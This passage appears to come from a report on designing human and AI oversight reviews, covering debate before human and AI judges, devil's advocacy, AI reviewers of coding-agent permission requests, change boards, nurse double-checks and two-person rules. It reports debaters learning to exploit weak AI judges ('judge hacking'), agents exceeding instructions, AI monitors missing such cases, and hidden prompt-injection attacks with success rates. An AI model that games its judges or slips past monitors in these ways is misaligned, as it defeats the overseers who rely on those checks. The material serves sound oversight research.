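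A judge without an opponent's help can check random parts of a long argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse what such checks can guarantee. In one of their examples, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has 1,000 requirements and breaks one of them, 100 random checks find the conflict less than 10% of the time. An opponent who has found the conflict can point to it, so the organiser needs only one check. If the schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements, 29 random checks find at least one conflict 95% of the time, so the organiser hardly needs an opponent.

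More checks also cause more wrong refusals, because one failed check is enough to reject a claim in Zhang and colleagues' procedure. If the organiser misreads 1% of correct entries as conflicts, 29 checks reject about a quarter of all sound schedules. Dividing an argument among several people can also lead to inconsistent judgments. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. Some judges caught invalid steps, but opinions of the same step varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

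Debate can also fail if both debaters are copies of one model, because they may miss the same flaws. A debater may also learn which weak arguments a particular judge tends to accept, which researchers call judge hacking. This happened in a 2026 experiment that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, even though the training also improved accuracy on mathematics.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

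Most research on devil's advocates in human groups comes from management and psychology. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that groups also do better with dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent proposes an alternative as well as attacking the plan. Both comparisons are with expert advice that nobody challenges, so an organisation that already collects independent judgements may gain less.

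De Dreu and Weingart note that a little disagreement makes people confront issues and consider other perspectives, but that this benefit breaks down as the conflict intensifies.

A sincere dissenter seems to work better than an appointed one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew believed the assigned position, one who they knew did not, and one whose belief they did not know. Participants produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates. Even the advocate known to believe the position did worse, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect. A chair who asks a worried colleague to "play devil's advocate" may therefore make that colleague's objection easier to dismiss.

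An earlier study by Nemeth and others suggests a reason. People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view. One can't change the mind of someone who is only playing a part, a point Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* also touches on. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), organisations like the technique because they hope for the benefits of dissent without the conflict.

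Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, because an appointed opponent can be better than none and still worse than someone who actually disagrees. However, Nemeth measured the thoughts people generated, not whether they reached the right decision. In practice, it makes sense to look for a real dissenter first. If reviewers have recorded private verdicts, the chair can see whether anyone objected and give that person time and access to the evidence, instead of assigning the role to someone else.

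### AI models as devil's advocates

An AI model is an obvious candidate for arguing against approval because it can object without risking colleagues' goodwill. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model in this role with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a program that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The language model argued against the program's advice in some groups and against the majority's view in others. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

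Only the version that kept replying and opposed the program's advice made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small, and a p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence when four versions were tested. The versions that opposed the majority had no significant effect. If the result holds, an opponent should challenge the evidence that everyone relies on, such as a test report, and not just the majority opinion. The most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a panel's satisfaction is a bad way to judge its opponent.

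Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in 24 groups, each with one junior member and three seniors. The groups discussed two business decisions, such as whom to promote. In one design, an AI model posted counterarguments after every eight messages, which made juniors more satisfied with the outcome. In the other, juniors could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then felt less safe disagreeing than they did without AI (3.2 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale). They had watched the seniors disregard their arguments, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

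The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the trial can't show whether the AI improved decisions, but it does show how easily a group can hear an objection and carry on. (Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, appear to describe 12 of the same groups, so the two papers should not count as separate trials.)

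Córdova and colleagues' AI facilitator also used devil's advocacy, but it combined this with two other techniques, so no one can tell how much of the groups' improvement came from the objections.

### Debate before human judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In later experiments, debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judges, who did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Much of this advantage disappeared when judges could see the same material as the debaters. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by showing judges evidence they lacked, and less by making bad arguments easier to recognise.

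Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. Before reading a debate, non-experts chose the statement they believed, and they chose again afterwards. About half of them started with a correct general belief about the topic.

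The study included 507 human judgements across five conditions. In the main debate condition, the number of people who answered correctly rose from 38 of 92 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). In the single-advocate condition, one model argued for its assigned statement, whether true or false, and the judge could question it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges became more confident.

The debate group improved significantly and the other group did not, but the debate group started ten points lower. In groups of this size, chance could explain its final lead of nine points. And 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The result is encouraging evidence that two opposing advocates can correct some mistaken beliefs, but one such judge's decision is not enough to justify releasing a model.

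Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the debate and discussion conditions. Carro and colleagues therefore put the judges into groups and gave confident judges more weight in each group's vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while under a simple majority vote it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting got only two more groups right than a simple majority did (47 of 72 instead of 45), so most of the improvement came from combining the debate with a vote. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

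### AI judges and outnumbered panel members

When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, debates no longer helped reliably. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that drop, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it.

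To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general view of the topic. They formed panels of three or seven judges, split almost evenly between the two views. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 52.5% and 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring the panel to agree after the debate lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The exception was panels of seven judges that mixed models from a pool of five, whose members improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the gain may not come from the difference in models.

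Discussion went wrong when judges in the minority gave up correct answers. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who were wrong switched to the right one in only 17.7%. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

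The pattern reversed in the mixed panels. Among seven judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 27.8%. The difference between mixed and identical panels was clear with seven judges but could be chance with three. The conclusions are limited because the beliefs were artificial, and the models were instructed both to hold a view and to revise it for strong reasons. Still, a lone objector on a panel of copies of the same model risks giving up a right answer, and an organisation that stages a debate before AI judges should count their separate verdicts without asking them to agree.

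### A critic who may also agree

A drawback of assigning positions is that one debater must argue for something false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a procedure that avoids this. A strong model solved a problem and defended its answer. A critic using the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled in a condition where it heard only the defence. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

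They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising incorrect ones. Each score falls if the judge misses answers of that kind or mistakes other answers for them. Macro-F1 penalises careless approval, which plain accuracy can reward. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 10 of them unsafe, the reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 47 out of 100. The reviewer who is right 80% of the time on both safe and unsafe proposals scores 66.

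The table shows how much the critic added, and in what share of its correct verdicts the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
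| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. Simpler instructions to the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, so the gains in these three pairings ranged from roughly 7 to 16 points. In the same pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrong refusals stayed about the same. An oversight body would want this result, because raising the bar for approval reduces wrong approvals only by refusing more safe proposals.

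In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less work of its own once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony. Because the two conditions always failed together, these five pairings can't show whether either one alone would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues also tested only problems with definite answers, and it is much harder to check whether a safeguard will hold for a year than to check the answer to a logic puzzle.

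Later exchanges made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when it saw only the answer and the critic's first statement as it did after a full debate. Two independent defenders of the answer were no substitute for a critic, at least on the programming problems. These results suggest that a panel with limited time could ask for one written objection and spend the remaining hours checking it. Finding the flaw in an argument too long to check in one step may still take several exchanges.

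### Whether to appoint an opponent

An opponent is useful if they stop enough wrong approvals to make up for the safe proposals they defeat. Suppose the opponent speaks after the panel has provisionally approved a proposal. Let d be the share of wrong approvals that the opponent reverses, f the share of right approvals that they reverse, and c the number of wrong refusals that are as bad as one wrong approval. Per 100 proposals, 10 of them unsafe, the standard panel approves 84.8 safe proposals and 0.58 unsafe ones. The opponent therefore does more good than harm if

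0.58 × d × c > 84.8 × f, or d/f > 146/c.

If a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the opponent must reverse wrong approvals at least 7.3 times as often as right ones to do more good than harm. An opponent who reverses 30% of the panel's wrong approvals can therefore reverse no more than about 4% of its right ones. An opponent who is merely eloquent, and defeats safe and unsafe proposals equally often, does more harm than good.

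For the panel whose members share one judgement in 40% of cases, the threshold is 69/c, or about 3.5 at the same cost ratio. This panel wrongly approves more proposals, so an opponent has more errors to catch. But d covers only proposals that the panel has already misjudged. An opponent who relies on the same misleading test report as the panel will catch few of these, however well they do on other cases.

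An organisation can estimate both shares by trying the procedure on past proposals with known outcomes and on test proposals with planted flaws. The judge first gives a verdict alone, the opponent records what they privately think, and the judge decides again after hearing the objection. The organisation should then appoint the opponent only if all of the following are true:

1. The judge alone approves some unsafe proposals. Otherwise the opponent can only cause delay and wrong refusals.
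2. The opponent recognises flaws that the judge missed, without objecting nearly as often to safe proposals.
3. The judge can check the objections and does so, by rerunning a test or reading the code, for example.
4. The final verdicts improve by enough to satisfy the inequality above.

If the second condition fails, the organisation needs an opponent with different evidence or skills. If the third fails, it should ask for objections that the judge can test, or have a red team demonstrate the problem. A trial with few wrong approvals gives only a rough estimate of d, but it can still show that an opponent never finds anything.

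The best form of opposition depends on what the review lacks. If a panel member sincerely disagrees with approval, they should present their own case. If nobody does, a critic who is free to agree is usually better than a devil's advocate, because the critic gives a sincere verdict that the panel can use as evidence. A red team is best when people can safely test a copy of the system. Two-sided debate is most promising when the judge lacks evidence that the debaters have. Nobody has compared all four on the same oversight decisions, so these preferences are a judgement based on separate experiments.

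### Signs of a token opponent

An organisation can appoint an opponent and still approve exactly what it would have approved without one. Some of the signs of this listed below follow from the experiments above, and others from the incentives involved.

- The opponent sees only the summary that the proposal's sponsors wrote. They can question its wording but can't discover what it leaves out.
- The objections would fit any proposal. "The tests may have missed something" is always true, whereas "the tests never gave the agent access to the backup server" gives the panel something to check.
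- Reviewers write down that they considered the objection, but not what they did to find out whether it was right. Judges in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings often behaved like this.
- Reviewers dismiss the objection because of who made it, as the seniors did with the AI in Lee and colleagues' trial. Having a senior reviewer answer each objection in writing makes this harder.
- The opponent's promotion or next contract depends on the team that wants approval.
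- The company has already announced the release date when the opponent starts work.
- After dozens of reviews, no objection has ever changed a verdict, a condition or a safeguard. The proposals may all have been sound, so the organisation should slip in one with a serious planted flaw and see whether it passes.

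## Reviewing routine decisions

Most oversight decisions are too small to justify a panel, a discussion or an appointed opponent. A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day to run a test, install a package or restart a server. To count as routine, a decision must be frequent, easy to undo and similar to past cases with known outcomes. Sending an email is not routine, however often agents do it, because it can't be undone. An agent's first changes with a new tool may be easy to reverse, but they aren't routine either, because there is no record of how such changes usually turn out.

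One reviewer is normally enough. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, as on the standard panel. Requiring a second approval would block 1.6 more unsafe requests, but also 158 more safe ones. Even ignoring the second reviewer's time, this is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A wrong approval is unlikely to be that much worse when engineers can undo it in minutes.

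### From written rule to escalation

The procedure starts with a written rule that settles the clearest cases without a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in use for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, the agent may read files and search code freely, because neither changes anything. It may also edit files inside the project, because developers can see and reverse the edits. The rule lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. Commands are classified by their effect, so a harmless-looking script that wipes a database counts as a deletion.

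A single reviewer then decides the cases the rule leaves open. In auto mode this is an AI reviewer, which makes a quick yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about requests that the check flags. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a request. If the reviewer refuses, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

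Afterwards, someone should audit a random sample of cases, large enough to reveal rare errors. The sample must include approvals that nobody questioned. In auto mode, for example, the slower check never reviews requests that the quick check let through, so it can't catch a dangerous one among them.

The last step is to escalate to a person when a stated condition is met. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Counting refusals works even if the reviewer doesn't notice that a case is unusual. The European Union's data protection supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over atypical cases, since many have no mechanism for doing so. Software can also check conditions such as whether a request touches customer data or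 costs more than a set amount.

### How far a rulebook steadies an AI reviewer

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much a written rule reduces the variation in an AI reviewer's verdicts. Epstein used 378 actions from nine runs of a wargame about an AI security incident. A player proposed an action and claimed some chance of success, a judge turned the claim into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Under the rulebook, a claimed chance of 60% gives a target of 9, and the arguments for and against the action can adjust the roll. Epstein kept every die roll fixed, so if an action succeeded under one ruling and failed under another, the judge caused the difference.

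Two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled on the same actions twice, six weeks apart. When they started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, the second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus and 6.1% for Gemini. When they could rule however they chose, it changed 15.9% for Opus and 13.5% for Gemini. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than re-running the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. An organisation that wants consistent verdicts on routine requests should therefore write the rule before considering which model applies it.

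The direction of the result is expected because a judge who starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But the judges did not simply copy the rulebook, since Opus kept its target in only 16% of rulings and was still the steadier of the two.

All of these figures measure how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are correct. Correctness can't be checked here because the game has no right answers and no human experts ruled on the same actions. A reviewer who approved every request would be perfectly stable but would never stop a bad one, and a bad rule produces the same wrong verdict every time.

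Epstein also had a panel of four AI models set the targets. The panel's outcomes differed from the rulebook's in 40 of the 378 cases. Under the panel, 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. An organisation that monitors only its approval rate could miss changes like these.

Escalating cases when a panel disagrees may not catch the fragile ones. The spread of the four judges' estimates in Epstein had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's, contrary to Epstein's prediction. Epstein did not re-run the panel, so nobody knows whether the spread would predict a change on a second run. The judges could also declare themselves unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement can still be informative, as Kohli's nine AI reviewers were right much more often when they were unanimous.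 An organisation should therefore check on its own cases that disagreement or professed doubt picks out the difficult ones before it relies on either.

Conclusions that depend on a few verdicts are especially fragile. One of the wargame's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein re-ran a judge. A company that widens an agent's permissions based on a dozen AI verdicts should at least get each verdict twice.

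### Change approval boards

Companies often add an approval step after a bad outage. Many send significant software changes to a change approval board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has studied these boards. By the time of Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle's *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, it had surveyed more than 31,000 professionals over six years.

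In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. A 2018 book on the 2014 to 2017 surveys, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, also reported no correlation between such approval and the failure rate.

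The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. DORA's measures of performance include speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so organisations with boards would rank lower even if the boards did no other harm. Surveys also can't show whether the board or the poor performance came first, and DORA observes that organisations often add approvals because their releases have gone wrong. Boards could therefore have prevented some failures without this showing in the data, by bringing troubled organisations back to the average.

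DORA nevertheless concludes that heavier approval makes matters worse. It argues that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. This explanation is plausible and fits the survey answers, but they don't prove it.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses records from a sample of financial firms, covering more than a million software changes they made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the changes that firms classed as major. The firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year.

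An approval rate of 90% doesn't by itself show that a board is failing, because more than 96% of major changes caused no incident and a perfect board would have approved nearly all of them. A board that rejects nothing is harder to defend, although it may have improved some proposals before approving them. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as schedulers, keeping changes from conflicting with each other. Scheduling is useful, but a company shouldn't count it as a safety review.

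The regulator also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents. This doesn't contradict DORA, since old arrangements don't necessarily involve many approvals. But the finding has the same weakness, because firms with frequent incidents are probably more likely to replace their arrangements.

For routine changes, DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague on the same team, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for changes that an early analysis flags as risky. The evidence doesn't establish that this is safer than review by a board, but the case for sending routine changes to a board is very weak, and doing so certainly delays them.

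### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, either for every drug or only for dangerous ones such as opioids. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors. Of the three studies they rated as good, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

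The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on wards for elderly patients. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so it probably missed many errors. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of those who had to double-check noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 9% of those who did not. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and the difference could be due to chance. Koyama and colleagues were right to call the evidence insufficient, but a second check may still be useful.

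A later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), helps explain the weak results. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses checked independently in 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. The required checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

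Errors were less likely (0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95) when nurses chose to do a double-check that the hospital did not require. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided a case needs it. But the nurses who ask for a second check may also be more careful to begin with, and the two intervals overlap so much that the difference between required and voluntary checks could be due to chance. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work.

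Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At the rate of errors prevented in the 1992 trial, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies concern different hospitals and drugs, but it shows how much time a small improvement can take when every case is checked.

Correlations in this field can be hard to interpret. In a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs is probably no worse than checking none. More likely, units with many errors introduced selective checks, or units with selective checks report their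 errors more diligently.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, responded to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. As the title indicates, the institute still favours independent checks where they are most useful. For AI, the equivalent would be to use a second reviewer only for requests that meet an escalation condition, and to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second until the second has given their own.

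### Approving without reading

People who approve the same kind of request all day gradually stop reading it. Psychologists call this habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that repeatedly turns out not to matter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

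Neither number proves carelessness, since most commands are safe and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the exercise changed the text of a permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

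The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers at work may well be more careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is probably too large for these objections to reverse. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing, because users chose the mode themselves and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

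Automatic review also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The second figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the cases it missed, the AI reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

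OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.0% of the time without review and 5.8% of the time with it. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Fewer than 0.1% succeeded against Claude models even without auto mode, so their result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer.

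Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A person who catches 13.6% of them lets through between eight and nine. An AI reviewer that catches 89% lets through about one. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, that adds 40 mistaken refusals, about four out of five of its total. A person who had to rule on every refusal would see mostly false alarms and could soon be approving by habit again. Auto mode partly avoids this by having the agent try another route first.

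Adding a second reviewer doesn't prevent inattention, because each may rely on the other. Koyama and colleagues mention this diffusion of responsibility as one reason double-checking may fail, along with junior nurses' reluctance to correct senior ones. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of unsafe requests together catch 96%. If each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75%, less than the 80% one attentive reviewer would catch. A developer who assumes the automatic reviewer has already caught anything dangerous may relax in the same way.

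### Signs that routine review has stopped working

Near-total approval is the easiest sign of an inattentive reviewer to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread because most requests really are safe. Occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, as in Anthropic's experiment, shows whether the reviewer is paying attention.

A very short review time can show that a reviewer didn't check a decision properly. Someone who approves a 400-line code change after 20 seconds can't have read it. A longer time proves less, because the person may have been doing something else. Records of completed checks can also mislead. In a hospital simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. An organisation should therefore ask its reviewers to note what they examined, at least in the cases it later audits.

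Drift takes longer to notice. Suppose a company lets an agent restart test servers without asking, and a year later one of those servers is handling customers' orders. The rule hasn't changed, but it now covers a decision that nobody meant to treat as routine. Users can also widen a rule themselves to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking permission, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, and therefore almost anything, since a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that broad.

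An auditor who checks only whether recent approvals turned out well won't detect drift until something fails. The auditor should also compare recent cases with those that justified the rule, and check whether anyone could still undo a mistake. Giving each permission an expiry date forces that comparison even when nothing has gone wrong.

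## Reviewing irreversible decisions

Wrongly approving a routine decision does little damage because someone can undo it. How irreversible a decision is depends on the losses and disruption that undoing it would cause, including any permanent losses. A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own computers, though this disrupts customers and loses revenue, but it is practically impossible to withdraw published weights.

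Irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that it depends partly on how far an effect would fade by itself. A model's published weights matter less once better models are available, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a stronger one exists.

Reversing a decision also may not undo its consequences. A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but cannot undo an attack the model has already helped someone carry out. Irreversible decisions can also look minor. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

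### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice between preserving and developing land to explain why an irreversible step calls for more caution than its average outcome suggests. An owner who preserves a forest today can still clear it next year, after learning more about its value, but clearing it now removes that choice.

Suppose publishing a model's weights gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Now suppose a review takes 1 off the payoff, catches 80% of bad cases and raises no false alarms. Reviewing first is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 7.5 on average, so the developer should wait for the review.

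If the developer could undo a mistake and lose only 5, acting at once would be worth 9.25, compared with 8.45 after a review. The review prevents 4% of the possible loss on average (80% of 5%), so it is worthwhile only if that loss is more than 25. False alarms make a review less valuable. If the review also refused 20% of good cases, it would be worth 5.6 when the loss is 100, which is still more than acting at once.

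Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A is the uncertain outcome of acting and refusing is worth 0, the value of learning the truth before choosing is

E[max(A, 0)] − max(E[A], 0),

where E means the average. The first term is the result for someone who finds out whether the case is good or bad and then decides. The second is the result for someone who has to decide on the average alone. When the loss is 100, the difference is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, which is the most that any review could be worth. When the loss is 5, the difference is only 0.25, so even a perfect review would be a waste at a price of 1.

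The difference is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, ignored it and used averages.

Waiting has this value only if someone learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states this condition and cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits properly. The same may be true of AI. If the chance of a bad outcome in the example were 0.5% instead of 5%, even perfect information would be worth only 0.5. A developer who can't tell whether the chance is closer to 0.5% or 5% should start by improving that estimate.

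### Two people who must both agree

An irreversible decision doesn't automatically require unanimity, although raising the approval bar is the most obvious precaution. In the example, a simple majority of the standard panel is still the best rule even though a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal.

A two-person rule, also known as the four-eyes principle, is the smallest panel that requires unanimity, since both people must agree. It is meant to catch honest mistakes and to stop one person from abusing their authority. The hospital studies of double-checking concern mistakes. Economists have tested the effect on abuse in laboratory games about bribery, with mixed results.

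In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants played bribers and officials for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money could then spend 4 units to give the briber 16, at a cost of 24 to outsiders. In some sessions other participants bore this cost, and in others it came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders.

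Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest option took effect if they disagreed even after that, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with a single official, compared with 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe and 42% with two who split it. If the two had decided independently, the veto could only have lowered the rate. It would have fallen to about 6% if each official had agreed to a quarter of the deals at random. Schikora concludes from the participants' choices and messages that pairs were better at working out how to keep receiving bribes, and that arguments about profit displaced concern for the people harmed.

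The game made collusion easy because both officials gained from a corrupt deal, they could talk privately, and the instructions never mentioned corruption. Another experiment, *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two people reduced corruption by making deals less certain. The benefit disappeared when the briber used an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

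None of these experiments involved AI or a safety review, but they suggest some precautions. At least one of the two approvers should gain nothing from approval, because two executives who will receive the same bonus when a model launches may offer little more protection than one. Both approvers should also record a verdict before they talk.

### What Article 14(5) requires

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification made by such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems recognise people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing faces, voices or other biometric data with a database. They include cameras used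 to find a wanted person in a crowd and software used to find public figures in a media archive.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is significant because a mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, which is hard to undo.

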